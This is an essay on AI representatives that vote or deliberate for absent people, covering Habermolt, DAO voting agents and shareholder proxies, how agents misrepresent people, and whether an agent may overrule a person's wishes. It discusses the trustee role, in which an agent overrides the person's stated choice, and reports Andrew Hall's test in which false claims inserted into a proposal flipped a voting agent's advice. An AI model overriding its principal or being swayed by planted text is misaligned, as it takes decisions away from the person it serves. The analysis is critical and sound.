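# When an AI Representative and the Person It Represents Disagree

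## How an AI representative takes part in a group decision

In delegated deliberation, AI systems take part in a group decision for people who are absent. Each system is an AI representative that acts on behalf of one human being (the person). It usually begins by interviewing the person. Then it states the person's view to the group, reads what the other representatives have written, and ranks or votes on the proposals that the systems draft from this exchange. The person may hear of the decision only afterwards.

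An AI representative works from an incomplete record of a person's views, and a group discussion can produce proposals that nobody thought to ask the person about. The representative will eventually say something, or vote for something, that the person would not have chosen. The people who build these systems and the groups that let them take part then have to decide whose judgement prevails and what the person can still undo.

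*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of AI representatives to a 2005 proposal for software agents in "e-democracy" and to César Hidalgo's "augmented democracy", which pairs every citizen with a digital twin. For years, software was too limited for serious tests of the idea. Such tests have begun now that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, can hold an interview and argue a case.

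### Mediation, simulation and delegation

In mediation, an older use of AI in group discussion, people take part themselves and the AI helps them to agree. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024. Participants write down their opinions, the system drafts a group statement, and the participants criticise the draft so that the system can improve it. Such a mediator can process thousands of opinions, but *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) points out that participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion moves on, so human attention limits the process.

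In a simulation, a researcher or company builds a model of a person, or of a whole population, from survey answers or demographic data and runs it to predict how people would react to a policy. The people being modeled have no say in the process. Low and Duys, in their July 2026 essay *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, consider this the decisive flaw, because even when the model is accurate, the people it imitates have no chance to step in and correct it.

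In delegated deliberation, the person is absent, as in simulation, but can still correct the system, as in mediation. By this definition, the system is a representative only if the person can correct it. Low and Duys accept that if people never return to check, the agent stops being their representative and instead reflects the firm that built the underlying model. They also grant that learning what someone would prefer falls well short of having authority to act for them.

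### From preferences to a decision

In this invented example, Ana rents a flat in a building of nine households. The landlord offers to install new heating in return for a rent rise, and the tenants' association must decide whether to accept. Ana works in the evenings, when the association meets, so an AI representative takes her place. The association is considering three proposals: accept the offer, refuse it, or make a counter-offer of half the rise.

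A preference is a comparison between options. Ana prefers the counter-offer to a refusal if she would choose it with only those two available. A ranking puts all the options in order, from best to worst. It records the order and leaves out the strength: Ana may barely distinguish her top two and dread the last one, and her ranking will look the same as that of a neighbour who hardly cares. An aggregation rule is the procedure that turns the individual votes or rankings into one collective result. Suppose the nine households rank the proposals like this:

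| Households | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Accept | Counter-offer | Refuse |
| 3 | Refuse | Counter-offer | Accept |
| 2 (one is Ana's) | Counter-offer | Refuse | Accept |

Under a rule that counts only first choices, "accept" wins with four votes. If the rule instead compares the proposals in pairs, the counter-offer wins, because five households prefer it to acceptance and six prefer it to refusal. Had Ana's representative mistakenly submitted the same ranking as the four households in the top row, "accept" would have beaten each of the other proposals by five to four, and the whole building would be paying the full rise.

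Pairwise comparison can also produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The Schulze method, which Habermolt uses, resolves cycles by comparing chains of pairwise wins. The strength of a chain is the strength of its narrowest win, and A finishes above B if the strongest chain from A to B is stronger than the strongest chain from B to A. If one option beats each of the others head-to-head, the method picks that option.

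### Habermolt, step by step

Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built Habermolt during a research fellowship in 2026 and describe it as the first public platform for AI-delegated deliberation. When Low and colleagues wrote their paper in May 2026, the platform had 140 deliberations, 159 agents (its word for AI representatives) and 2,404 opinions, or about 17 opinions per deliberation.

The agent starts by interviewing each new user. It is instructed to chat casually, in short messages with one question at a time, and to save whatever the person reveals about their values. These notes form its memory, a free-text document that it uses in every deliberation. The interview already has some influence on the result. In Low and Duys's example of a deliberation on banning social media for under-15s, the same parent leans towards a ban if the agent asks about children's mental health, and against it if the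 agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

An agent can join a deliberation in two ways. The person can send it to a particular one, which starts a longer interview on that topic. Otherwise, each time a timer called the "heartbeat" goes off, the agent reviews the open deliberations and joins those for which its memory of the person seems sufficient. It does this without contacting the person. Low and colleagues note that users need not be aware of most of the deliberations their agents contribute to.

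When it joins, the agent writes an opinion of two to four sentences. Its instructions require a clear claim in the first sentence and forbid words such as "however". If the memory gives no clear signal, the agent should write that it has no clear position. The ban on hedging keeps the agent from blandly surveying both sides, but it could also make a person with a slight leaning sound firmly convinced.

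Agents can read all the opinions in a deliberation, and any agent may propose a candidate statement, a short text that the whole group might endorse. Although an agent's opinion is supposed to represent one person's view, agents are instructed to write statements that express common ground among everyone's views. Every agent then ranks all the candidates by how well each fits its person's values and whether it takes a clear position. The platform sets the second criterion and requires agents to rank vague statements low, even if the person an agent represents likes a vague statement because it commits the group to very little.

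The Schulze method picks the winner from these rankings. A deliberation has no rounds or fixed end, but whoever opened it can close it. When a new candidate arrives, the platform inserts it in the middle of each existing ranking and recalculates the winner. An agent can move the candidate up or down at its next heartbeat. Until then, the candidate holds a position that neither the agent nor the person it represents chose.

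The person can later rewrite the opinion, tell the agent to rewrite it, or withdraw it. They can also change the ranking, the memory and any statement the agent proposed. The platform recalculates the result after each change. A weekly email shows the person the recent action that a separate AI model rates as most likely to misrepresent them, but few people ever make a correction.

Low and colleagues compared their procedure with nine alternatives on ten deliberations, using two AI models as judges. In 62% of clear verdicts under one judge and 93% under the other, Habermolt's winning statement matched the participants better than one that a single AI model wrote from all the opinions at once. On a five-point scale of how readily an official could act on a statement, Habermolt's winner scored 2.2 and 1.5, while a statement from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. Low and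 Duys liken their process to a popularity contest that favours statements nobody objects to. The judges worked from stored profiles and opinions, and nobody asked the users themselves, so the test measures how well the statements fit what the platform had recorded about its users.

Anthis and colleagues asked 746 people in the United States to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities using three procedures, and to rate each procedure. When agents represented people, each agent sent one message per round of discussion while a separate AI writer revised a draft. Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they took part in the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an agent interviewed them and spoke for them, and 6.1 when a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. Their fairness ratings did not differ significantly between speaking for themselves and being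 represented by an agent. Most participants felt that their agent had represented them accurately, though one complained that it got "steamrolled". The other people in every discussion were simulated, so these ratings are weak evidence of how Ana would feel in a discussion with her real neighbours.

### Shareholders, online organisations and citizens

Shareholder voting has drawn one of the more detailed proposals. People who own shares through a mutual fund normally leave the voting to the fund's manager. Some large managers now let investors choose among ready-made voting policies, but only 2% of eligible investors opted in to the pilot at Vanguard, according to Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*. They would give each investor an AI representative that estimates, from the investor's stated preferences, the probability that he or she would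 support a proposal. The fund multiplies each probability by the investor's share of the fund and adds up the results:

support = Σ (share of investor *i*) × (probability that investor *i* says yes)

In an invented example, a fund has three investors who hold 50%, 30% and 20%, and their predicted probabilities of voting yes are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4. Weighted by holdings, support is 0.45 + 0.06 + 0.08, or 59%. Fulay and colleagues would also allow the fund to round each probability to a yes or a no before adding, which would make support exactly 50%, so the fund's choice of how to treat predictions can affect the result. They also hope that later models will predict how investors would vote if they had more time and knowledge, which may differ from how they would vote today. They describe the scheme as mostly aggregative, meaning that it adds up votes and the representatives do not argue with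 one another.

A cruder arrangement without AI is already spreading in the United States, in which shareholders who enrol give a standing instruction to vote their shares as the board recommends at every meeting. *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* (Hunter, 2026) reports that staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission cleared Tesla's plan in September 2026 and that any other company may copy it. Companies like the idea because individual investors vote at a rate of about 30%, compared with roughly 77% for institutions. Goldman Sachs lets people who enrol in its version change their vote on a single proposal or leave altogether. The activist investor James McRitchie called the approved design "blatantly one-sided" and wanted standing instructions that follow the investor's own priorities, which is roughly what an AI representative would offer. JP Morgan's asset management arm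 has replaced its outside voting advisers with an in-house AI tool, according to Net Zero Investor's *AI and proxy voting*, but that tool works for the manager rather than for any individual investor.

AI agents already cast votes that count in some online organisations. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that runs on a blockchain and decides on proposals by a vote, usually in proportion to the tokens that members hold. Event Horizon, which serves several DAOs, copies each proposal, has its users' agents vote on the copy, and casts its whole pool of voting power for the winning side. A user's part of the pool can therefore go to the other side even if the agent votes exactly as the user wished. Each user states general wishes in a chat, and the agent acts on them until told otherwise and reports back. According to Event Horizon's *Technical specifications*, all the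 agents run on the same model and differ only in the personality and memory stored for each user.

Event Horizon's *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]* defends all this by arguing that 1,000 agents that represent 1,000 people with 95% accuracy are clearly superior to ten people who vote for themselves without error. That comparison considers how many people's wishes are counted, but not whether anyone agreed to the method. Arbitrum had lent Event Horizon the voting power of 7 million tokens to bring more people into its decisions. Curia, a participant in the Arbitrum DAO, objected that the turn to AI agents "was not part of the original mandate" and voted to take all of the voting power back. Other organisations have similar plans. NEAR Foundation's *AI Governance Product Roadmap* moves from agents that assist human voters to agents that vote as their proxies, with the first of these due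 in early 2026. Event Horizon's agents were probably voting before Habermolt opened, so Low and Duys's claim to be first holds for deliberation but not for AI voting in general.

For public elections there are only proposals. *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an excerpt from Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders' book *Rewiring Democracy*, describes a proxy that would help with ballot measures. It would answer alone where the voter's past behaviour makes the position clear, and ask the voter where it does not. Schneier and Sanders suggest that a ballot could then hold hundreds of questions. In a more radical version, millions of proxies would debate and vote as one legislature. Lavi's *One Person, One Bot* (2025) proposes that version. Each citizen would have an agent that votes on every bill, and the citizen would decide how much freedom to give it and when to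 step in. Lavi concedes that the plan is close to paradoxical, because the people with the power to introduce it would have to give that power up.

Voters already ask chatbots for advice. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) describes an experiment during Japan's February 2026 election in which five AI models overwhelmingly directed voter profiles with left-leaning policy views to the Japanese Communist Party. A voter can ignore bad advice, but an AI representative casts its vote unless somebody stops it.

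### Where Ana and her representative can part

In the invented tenants' association, Ana said in her interview that her flat is cold in winter, that money is tight, and that she could live with a small rise. Her representative wrote, "Ana wants the new heating and accepts that it will cost more." Both parts of that sentence are based on what she said, but she would have started with the money, and her neighbours now count her as a supporter of the offer.

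The ranking can be wrong even if the opinion is right. Ana ranks the counter-offer first, refusal second and the full rise last, but in the interview she never had to choose between the last two. Her representative has to infer that preference from the information it has, and because she complained about the cold, it places the full rise above refusal.

Then another household's representative proposes a compromise in which the landlord phases in the full rise over three years and also repairs the windows. Nobody has asked Ana about either, so if her representative supports the compromise, it goes beyond anything she has said. She may be delighted or appalled, and she may not know which until she sees the figures.

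The last step is a yes-or-no vote on the final text. A representative that has described Ana's views correctly all evening can still vote for a deal she would reject, perhaps because the other side argued well or because refusing seemed likely to bring a worse offer. By the time she reads the report, the association may have told the landlord the result, and the landlord may have ordered the boiler. She can still edit the opinion, but other people are now relying on the vote.

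## What counts as a disagreement

In the invented tenants' association, Ana's representative votes for the compromise, which phases in the full rise and repairs the windows. Whether that vote departs from her wishes depends on which wishes it should match. It goes against her instruction a month ago to oppose the full rise. It fits the best prediction of her choice, because in her interview she described a cold flat and a dread of sudden bills, and the compromise helps with both. If somebody rang her now, she would say no, because her employer has just cut her hours. The vote fits her considered judgement, meaning what she would choose after learning the relevant facts and hearing the arguments, because the window repairs would save her more on fuel than the rise costs.

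A departure is therefore a difference between what the representative did and one named reference choice, on the same question and with the same options open. The options must be the same because the counter-offer is no longer available at the final vote. Ana liked the counter-offer best, but that doesn't show whether she would take the compromise or no deal.

None of the four reference choices is easy to use. The only way to learn what Ana would choose now is to ask her, but she has a representative because she is often unavailable. Anyone can check an earlier instruction, but it may be out of date, and it can't cover proposals that nobody had thought of. A prediction is always available, but if the prediction and the vote come from the same stored notes, they will match even when the notes are wrong. Habermolt's weekly email has this weakness, since the AI model that looks for likely misrepresentation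 compares the agent's actions with its stored memory of the user. Considered judgement allows for facts that Ana hasn't seen, but nobody can observe it until she sees them, and a representative could use it to excuse almost any vote. A representative acting as a delegate tries to match her present choice, while one acting as a trustee does what it judges best for her, which is closer to her considered judgement.

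### Five causes

The standard here is what Ana would choose if somebody asked her now. The representative's vote can differ from that choice for at least five reasons.

The representative may have misread her, for instance by taking her complaint about the cold to mean that she would rather pay the full rise than refuse the offer. Fixing this means correcting the notes and then redoing every opinion, ranking and vote that relied on them. In Habermolt, correcting the agent's memory changes only what it does later. Low and colleagues acknowledge that users have to find and fix its earlier contributions one by one.

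The notes may also have been right, and Ana has since changed her mind. She could accept a small rise in October but can't in November, now that she is working fewer hours. The representative needs a new instruction from that date, but what it said in October was not a mistake. In the budget experiment by Anthis and colleagues, participants divided the money themselves before and after an agent spoke for them, and the two divisions differed by 13.9 percentage points on average. No group answered twice with nothing in between, so this figure combines real changes of mind, including any that the debate caused, with ordinary inconsistency.

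The representative may also know something that Ana doesn't. Suppose it has read in the landlord's safety report that the old boiler will fail its inspection in spring, so a refusal could leave the building without heating. The right response is to show Ana the report and let her choose again, not to edit the notes. The disagreement is over if she then agrees with the vote. If she still objects, something other than missing information caused it.

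Even when Ana and her representative have the same facts, they can weigh them differently. The representative thinks lower energy use is worth some years of higher rent, while Ana would rather keep the money. More information won't settle this, so she has to tell the representative how much each consideration matters to her, or switch to a model whose own priorities interfere less.

A model's priorities are hard to correct for in advance. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared models' answers to Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that helps voters find like-minded candidates, with their positions on 48 federal referendums from 2021 to 2026. The models were closest to the left on the questionnaire and to the centre on the referendums, and a model's questionnaire result did not predict which way it leaned on the referendums. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026)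 tested Google's Gemini on respondents to a German election survey. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD much more often than an expert model did, and hardly ever recommended the left-wing Die Linke or the BSW. Instructions can also affect the result. In *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), a model's vote for the same voter could change when the researchers switched its instructions from the delegate role to the trustee role.

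Finally, the representative may know that Ana ranks refusal above the full rise and still vote against her preference as a tactic. It expects the neighbours to accept the landlord's original offer, so it offers her support in exchange for the phase-in and the windows. If the trade is bad, the remedy is to narrow her mandate, the range of deals she authorises in advance, and to have the representative report what each concession gained. Correcting the notes would do harm, because they would then wrongly record that she likes the full rise.

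Participants in the budget experiment generally agreed that their agent had said only things they would have said themselves. But Anthis and colleagues had varied how cooperative the agents were, and people with less cooperative agents more strongly preferred being represented to speaking for themselves. Participants' judgements of their agent's accuracy explained almost none of the difference in satisfaction between being represented and speaking for themselves. A representative can apparently state somebody's views correctly and still bargain badly for them. In 5,947 simulated discussions, agents told to be less cooperative moved the final budget closer to what the simulated people they represented had wanted.

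Suppose Ana opens the app and changes "yes" to "no". If the platform records only "edited", the record doesn't show which remedy to apply. Low and colleagues identify part of this problem on Habermolt, which can't distinguish a user who is correcting the agent from one whose view has changed. They suggest asking users which it is when they make the edit. Edits are also rare on Habermolt, where only 8 of the 91 users whose Habermolt-hosted agents had submitted an opinion had ever revised one.

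Their suggestion would cover misreadings and changes of mind. But Ana can't report that her representative had read a safety report or traded away her vote unless it tells her, so the platform would also have to store the representative's reasons at the time of the vote. With both records, a few questions would sort most cases:

- Were the notes right on the day of the interview? If not, the representative misread her.
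- Are they still right? If not, she has changed her mind.
- Does she come round when she sees what the representative saw? Then she lacked a fact.
- Did it knowingly vote for something she ranks lower, in return for something else? Then it made a concession.

If none of these applies, a difference in values is the likeliest explanation. Several causes can also be at work in one vote.

### The same words or the same result

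These questions concern a single vote. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, set out a general test of whether a representative stands in for somebody properly. They start with an exact clone. Let *x* be the situation, including everything said so far, and *u* something a participant might say next. The representative is a clone if it would say each thing with the same probability as the person:

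P(representative says *u* | *x*) = P(person says *u* | *x*), for every *x* and *u*

Jarrett and colleagues consider this test both "too strong" and "too weak". It is too strong because much of what people say doesn't affect the decision. Ana might write "the radiators are hopeless" where her representative writes "the heating is inadequate", and the association would treat the two alike.

It is too weak because a discussion has several steps and small mismatches build up. If a representative matches Ana 95% of the time at each of five steps, and its errors are independent, it matches her at all five only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). This objection applies only to imperfect copies, since Jarrett and colleagues proved that an exact clone always leads to the same expected results as the original. In practice every copy is imperfect, and closeness at each step doesn't guarantee a close result.

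Their preferred test looks at the result. Let *g* be the value of the final outcome to the person, and let E stand for the expected value, which is the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probability. A good representative satisfies

E[*g* | representative takes part] = E[*g* | person takes part]

A representative's score is the largest gap between the two sides across a chosen set of decision procedures and ways of valuing outcomes. A lower score is better.

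Ana's case shows why the choice of procedures matters. Her true ranking is counter-offer, refuse, accept, but her representative submits counter-offer, accept, refuse. If the nine households compare the three original proposals in pairs, the counter-offer still beats acceptance by five to four and refusal by six to three. The representative passes because its error doesn't change the outcome.

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the landlord rejects the counter-offer, in which case the association falls back on whichever of the other two options wins head-to-head. With Ana's true ranking, refusal wins by five to four. With the ranking her representative submitted, acceptance wins by five to four. If the counter-offer is worth 10 to her, refusal 4 and acceptance 0 (invented values), then:

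- with her own ranking: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2
- with her representative's ranking: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.0

The same mistake is harmless under one procedure and costs her 1.2 under the other.

Jarrett and colleagues tried their test on records of 1,662 Habermas Machine discussions among 2,290 people in the United Kingdom, in groups of three to five. They replaced only the participants' criticisms of the mediator's draft statement. They trained language models to write the criticisms each participant would have written, given that person's opinion on the topic and their opinions and criticisms on other topics. Models given only demographic details did much worse.

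The estimated value of the final statement to the participants fell significantly when the criticisms came from untrained models, but little or not at all when they came from trained ones. Another AI model made these estimates, and nobody asked the participants. Jarrett and colleagues note that their representatives are meant to simulate decisions, not to replace the people who make them.

A test of results can miss a misstatement of someone's views, as one of their examples shows. A participant had warned that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people abroad. Writing in that person's place, the smaller trained model left out the warning and agreed with the draft, which it wrote "captures the nuances of the issue well". If the mediator would have produced an equally good statement anyway, the model passes the test, but the participant could fairly object to being misquoted. Ana has the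 same complaint if her neighbours come away thinking that she supported the landlord, whatever the association decides.

A representative can also pass because the person never had any influence. When the researchers replaced only one participant's criticism, even their weakest model barely changed the final statement, probably because the mediator tends to disregard outlying criticisms. If a group ignores Ana, any representative would produce the same result as she would have.

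The test is also odd in requiring the two expected values to be equal. If the representative bargains better than Ana would have, the values differ and it fails, so it has to reproduce her mistakes too. This is reasonable for a simulation, but someone who sends a representative to negotiate may well want it to bargain better than they would.

### How well models predict a person's choices

People's endorsement of their AI representative can mislead, although Jarrett and colleagues accept that it is the firmest evidence of good representation. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) helped 12 people in the United Kingdom build agents to express their preferences about home energy. The participants corrected a written description of themselves, compared their answers to test questions with the agent's, and refined the description where the answers differed. Ten of the 12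 strongly agreed that their agent represented them well.

Fell then asked the participants and their agents new questions separately, and their answers matched better on some questions than on others. Participants sometimes answered "neither", but the agents never did, and the agents' views were stronger and more alike. On whether to slow down electric car charging when renewable supply was low, whenever an agent and its person took opposite sides, the agent was in favour and the person was against. The agents matched their people best where the participants agreed with one another, which is where knowing the individual matters least.

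During the interviews, some participants preferred the agent's answer to their own, and a few changed their view to match it. A person and an agent can therefore agree because the person moved towards the agent. With 12 participants, the study is too small to show how common this is, but the possibility is a reason to collect people's answers before they see the representative's.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, did this on a much larger scale. The current version of their study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 adults in the United States for about two hours. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on politics, religion, family and trust in institutions, and did so again two weeks later. The model then predicted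 each person's first set of answers to 150 questions, without seeing their answer to the question it was predicting.

| Basis for the prediction | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| The most common answer among all participants | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a smaller model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
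| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic details predict a person's answers barely better than guessing the most common answer. When the model had only those details, its answers matched those of a generic simulation, based on no particular person, more often (75%) than the actual person's (61%). With the interview and survey answers, they matched the person's more often (73%) than the generic simulation's (64%). The full two-hour interview may not be necessary, since accuracy fell only to 67.1% when the researchers removed a random 80% of each interview.

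The participants also played five games with real money, in which they decided how much to share with, trust or cooperate with somebody else. But no version of the model predicted their choices better than assuming that everybody would make the average choice, and the interviews didn't help. If a representative has to bargain with a neighbour for Ana, what she has told an interviewer about her values may be little help in predicting how she would respond to the neighbour's offer.

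Other accuracy figures look similar but measure different things. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) simulated 500 members of a German household panel and reached 78.8% on 183 questions. Their score gives partial credit for near misses, so answering 6 when the person said 5 on a seven-point scale earns 0.83. They also describe an experiment by Peng and colleagues (2025) in which a model scored 74.8% with a detailed profile of the person, 74.6% with demographic details alone, and 73.4% with no information about the person. A model can therefore do fairly well on such a score with almost no information about the individual.

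A simpler task is to predict which of two policies somebody will pick. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used 8,719 such choices by 267 participants during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Models from 2023 and 2024 that were trained on half of the participants predicted the other half's choices correctly about 69% to 77% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The models were less accurate for conservatives and centrists than for liberals, so those two groups were at greater risk of being misrepresented.

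### How consistently people repeat their own answers

The last row of the table above shows that people matched their own earlier answers only about four times in five. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) examined this kind of inconsistency in more detail in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. They repeated some of the choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order in which the patients and their characteristics appeared.

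In the larger of the two studies, which analysed 52 people, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time in three easy cases and 86% to 88% of the time in three cases that divided the group. Only five people were perfectly consistent. In the divisive cases, people took longer over answers that broke with their usual choice, so haste doesn't seem to be the reason for the inconsistency. The more evenly matched the two patients were by a person's own priorities, the more often that person switched.

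This limits what a representative can learn from one interview. When Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each session, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible comparisons. The figure was 89% for an artificial decision-maker that followed fixed rules without error. Limited data therefore explains some of the disagreement, and the person's own variation probably explains much of the rest.

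People's agreement with themselves is still not a ceiling on a representative's accuracy. Suppose somebody gives their usual answer with probability *s*, independently on each occasion. Two of their answers to a yes-or-no question then match with probability

*s*² + (1 − *s*)²

If *s* is 0.87, this comes to about 0.77. A representative that always gave the person's usual answer would match them 87% of the time, more often than one that repeated their last answer. Park and colleagues' 79.5% is therefore a useful benchmark that a model could in principle beat.

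If Ana is torn between the compromise and no deal, one mismatch between her answer and her representative's vote is weak evidence that it misread her. Asking her again on another day would reveal more. If her answer keeps changing, she may have no settled preference for the vote to contradict.

A representative's recommendations can be unstable too. Andrew Hall, a political scientist, built a voting agent and describes the results in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*. He gave the agent an account of his views on how companies should be run, and then a proposal from Microsoft shareholders for the company to publish a report on how its AI might endanger human rights. The agent recommended voting against it, for the reasons Hall would have given. When Hall added text to the proposal, including false claims about who supported it, without changing the request, the agent recommended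 voting in favour.

Hall also built an agent to follow the principles of ISS, a firm that advises large investors on how to vote. The agent agreed with ISS on more than 90% of 35 real proposals, but small changes to its instructions shifted that rate noticeably, and reframing one proposal reversed its advice. Hall ran these tests informally and alone, on models that have since been replaced, and found that models often recognise such manipulation. The tests still show that a representative can understand the person correctly and vote the wrong way because it misreads the proposal.

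To Ana, this would look just like a case where her representative knows something she doesn't. If it has to show her what it relied on, she can check whether the supposed fact is true. Hall also recommends that voting tools warn users when a small change in wording reverses the advice. Such a warning would be useful in Ana's building, where the landlord writes the offer.

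## Whether to follow the person's wishes or their interests

In the invented tenants' association, the compromise would save Ana more on fuel than it adds to her rent, but she would refuse it if asked today. If her representative knows both things, it votes no as a delegate, because she would, or yes as a trustee, because the deal is better for her. Political theorists have argued over this choice for two and a half centuries, mostly about members of parliament, and families face a version of it when a patient can no longer speak.

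### Burke and Pitkin on representation

The classic defence of the trustee role is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, given in November 1774 to the voters who had elected him to Parliament. The city's other member had said that voters' instructions should bind their representatives. Burke replied that a member should give voters' wishes great weight and put their interests before his own, but that he also owes them his judgement and "betrays, instead of serving" them if he gives it up to follow their opinion.

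Burke thought government was a matter of reason, and saw no sense in deciding a question before debating it. He accepted that if government were a matter of will, the voters' will should prevail. He also held that Parliament was "not a congress of ambassadors from different and hostile interests" but the assembly of one nation with one interest, so once elected he was a member of Parliament rather than of Bristol.

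Little of this applies to Ana. Nine representatives who each speak for one household are much like the congress of ambassadors Burke described. Much of her decision is also a matter of will in his sense, since only she can judge how much hardship this winter is worth bearing for a warmer flat.

Burke's speech gives little support to the idea that an AI should decide what is good for Ana. Pitkin (1967), in *The Concept of Representation*, explains that he thought of interests as few, broad and mostly economic, such as the agricultural interest, which existed apart from any particular farmers. He almost never wrote of one person's interest. He also believed that most people were incapable of governing themselves and needed a natural elite to govern them.

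The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* associates the delegate role most closely with James Madison, who warned that "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm". The same worry holds for AI representatives, because a rule that lets them overrule people would apply to bad models as well as good ones.

Hanna Pitkin thought both sides were right about what representing means. A representative needs some independence to act, but the person must also in some sense be acting through it. She concluded that a representative should promote the person's interest while staying responsive to their wishes, so that the person "does not object to what is done in his name". It need not follow those wishes in every act, but it should not be in serious and persistent conflict with them. By this standard, a representative could vote against Ana's wishes once and still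 represent her, but not if it did so regularly.

The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld separates three things that the old debate conflated: whose good the representative pursues, whose judgement it relies on, and how far it responds to sanctions. Burke pursued the good of the nation and relied on his own judgement. Ana's representative pursues her good in both roles, but the roles differ in whose judgement of her good it relies on. Neither role allows it to vote for the compromise on the grounds that the deal is best for the whole building. Sanctions also work differently. Voters can remove a member of parliament who ignores them, and the prospect may restrain him beforehand, but Ana can probably switch her representative off only after the vote.

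### The trustee's argument

Applied to Ana, the case for the trustee role has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The representative knows more than Ana about what the deal would do.
2. It aims at Ana's good.
3. Ana would endorse that aim.
4. So it should vote for what it judges best for her, even against her stated wish.

The claim about knowledge is the easiest to defend. A model can read the landlord's contract, the fuel prices and the boiler's safety report much faster than Ana can. But whether the deal is good for her also depends on her working hours, her savings and whether she plans to move, which she knows better than the model does. In Park and colleagues' study, even a two-hour interview didn't help the model predict how people would behave in games with real money. How often Ana and the model would each be right has to be calculated separately.

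The claim about aims is harder to assess because somebody has to define Ana's good. A human trustee might care about her or fear a lawsuit, but a model works from its training and instructions, so in practice the developer supplies the definition. Theorists don't agree on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what people want from what is good for them whether or not they want it, and reports that political scientists turned to expressed preferences because they had no way to measure the latter. The philosopher Brian Barry proposed that a policy is in someone's interest if it increases their opportunities to get what they want. That definition suits a representative because it lets the person decide what to want. Under it, lower bills are in Ana's interest because she can spend the money on anything, but it doesn't determine whether she should accept a harder year now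 for a warmer flat later.

Almost anyone would agree that their representative should try to do what is good for them. Fewer might agree that it may vote yes after they have said no, and the argument from endorsement depends on their agreeing to that. *From Delegates to Trustees* leaves to future research whether people would endorse a trustee once they understood the trade-offs.

The timing of the endorsement matters too. If Ana approves only afterwards, when the flat is warm, she may just have got used to the result. Some participants in Fell's study changed their view to match their agent's as soon as they saw its answer. If she agrees beforehand that the representative may overrule her on certain questions, her consent means much more, but the representative's power then comes from her, and she can take it back.

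The conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true. Ana's doctor knows more about diet than she does, wants her to be healthy and fully agrees with her on that aim, but he still has no right to choose her dinner. The argument also needs the premise that, on this question, reaching a better decision matters more than letting Ana decide for herself.

### Raz's test for legitimate authority

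The legal philosopher Joseph Raz built that missing premise into his "service conception" of authority, a theory of when one person has a duty to follow another's directives. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions:

- **Normal justification:** the person acts better on the reasons she already has if she tries to follow the directives than if she doesn't.
- **Dependence:** the authority bases its directives on its own attempt to weigh those same reasons.
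- **Independence:** on this matter, acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself.

If an authority meets these conditions, its directive replaces the person's own weighing of the reasons, rather than being one more reason for her to weigh.

*Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani 2021) illustrates the theory with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member who doesn't care about water toys loses nothing by leaving the matter to the board, so the board easily meets the independence condition. But if making the decision is an important exercise of a member's autonomy, the board may fail the condition even if it judges better. Raz valued autonomy because people partly create what is valuable in their lives through the projects and commitments they choose. In Ana's building, the make of the boiler is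 like the water toys, but deciding what she will go without to stay in her home is much closer to the kind of choice Raz wanted to protect.

The dependence condition requires the representative to weigh Ana's reasons. If it supports the deal only because the model it runs on is biased towards lower energy use, it hasn't done so and has no authority over her, even if the deal turns out well.

Raz also wrote that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Kirby finds Raz inconsistent about whether they must actually believe it. Raz claimed that following an authority preserves a person's self-reliance because her own judgement leads her to recognise it, which is true only if belief is required. But he also defended governments that act on a true view of the good which some citizens reject, and this defence fails if belief is required.

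There is a good reason to require a person's consent before an AI representative decides for her. Someone who receives a directive can refuse to act on it, but Ana's representative votes in her name and she reads about it the next day, so her judgement plays no part unless she decided beforehand to leave the question to the representative. Raz's theory therefore gives her a good reason to hand over some decisions, but it gives the representative little reason to take them over unasked.

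Ana may also struggle to tell which decisions to hand over. Placani argues that people often can't establish whether following an authority helps them do what they have reason to do, and may have no common scale for comparing a better decision with the value of deciding for themselves. Ana will see the effects of the heating vote over years, and she will never see what would have happened after a refusal. She could learn more from small, frequent decisions with quick results, but a good record on those is weak evidence of good decisions about her rent.

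### Models in the trustee role

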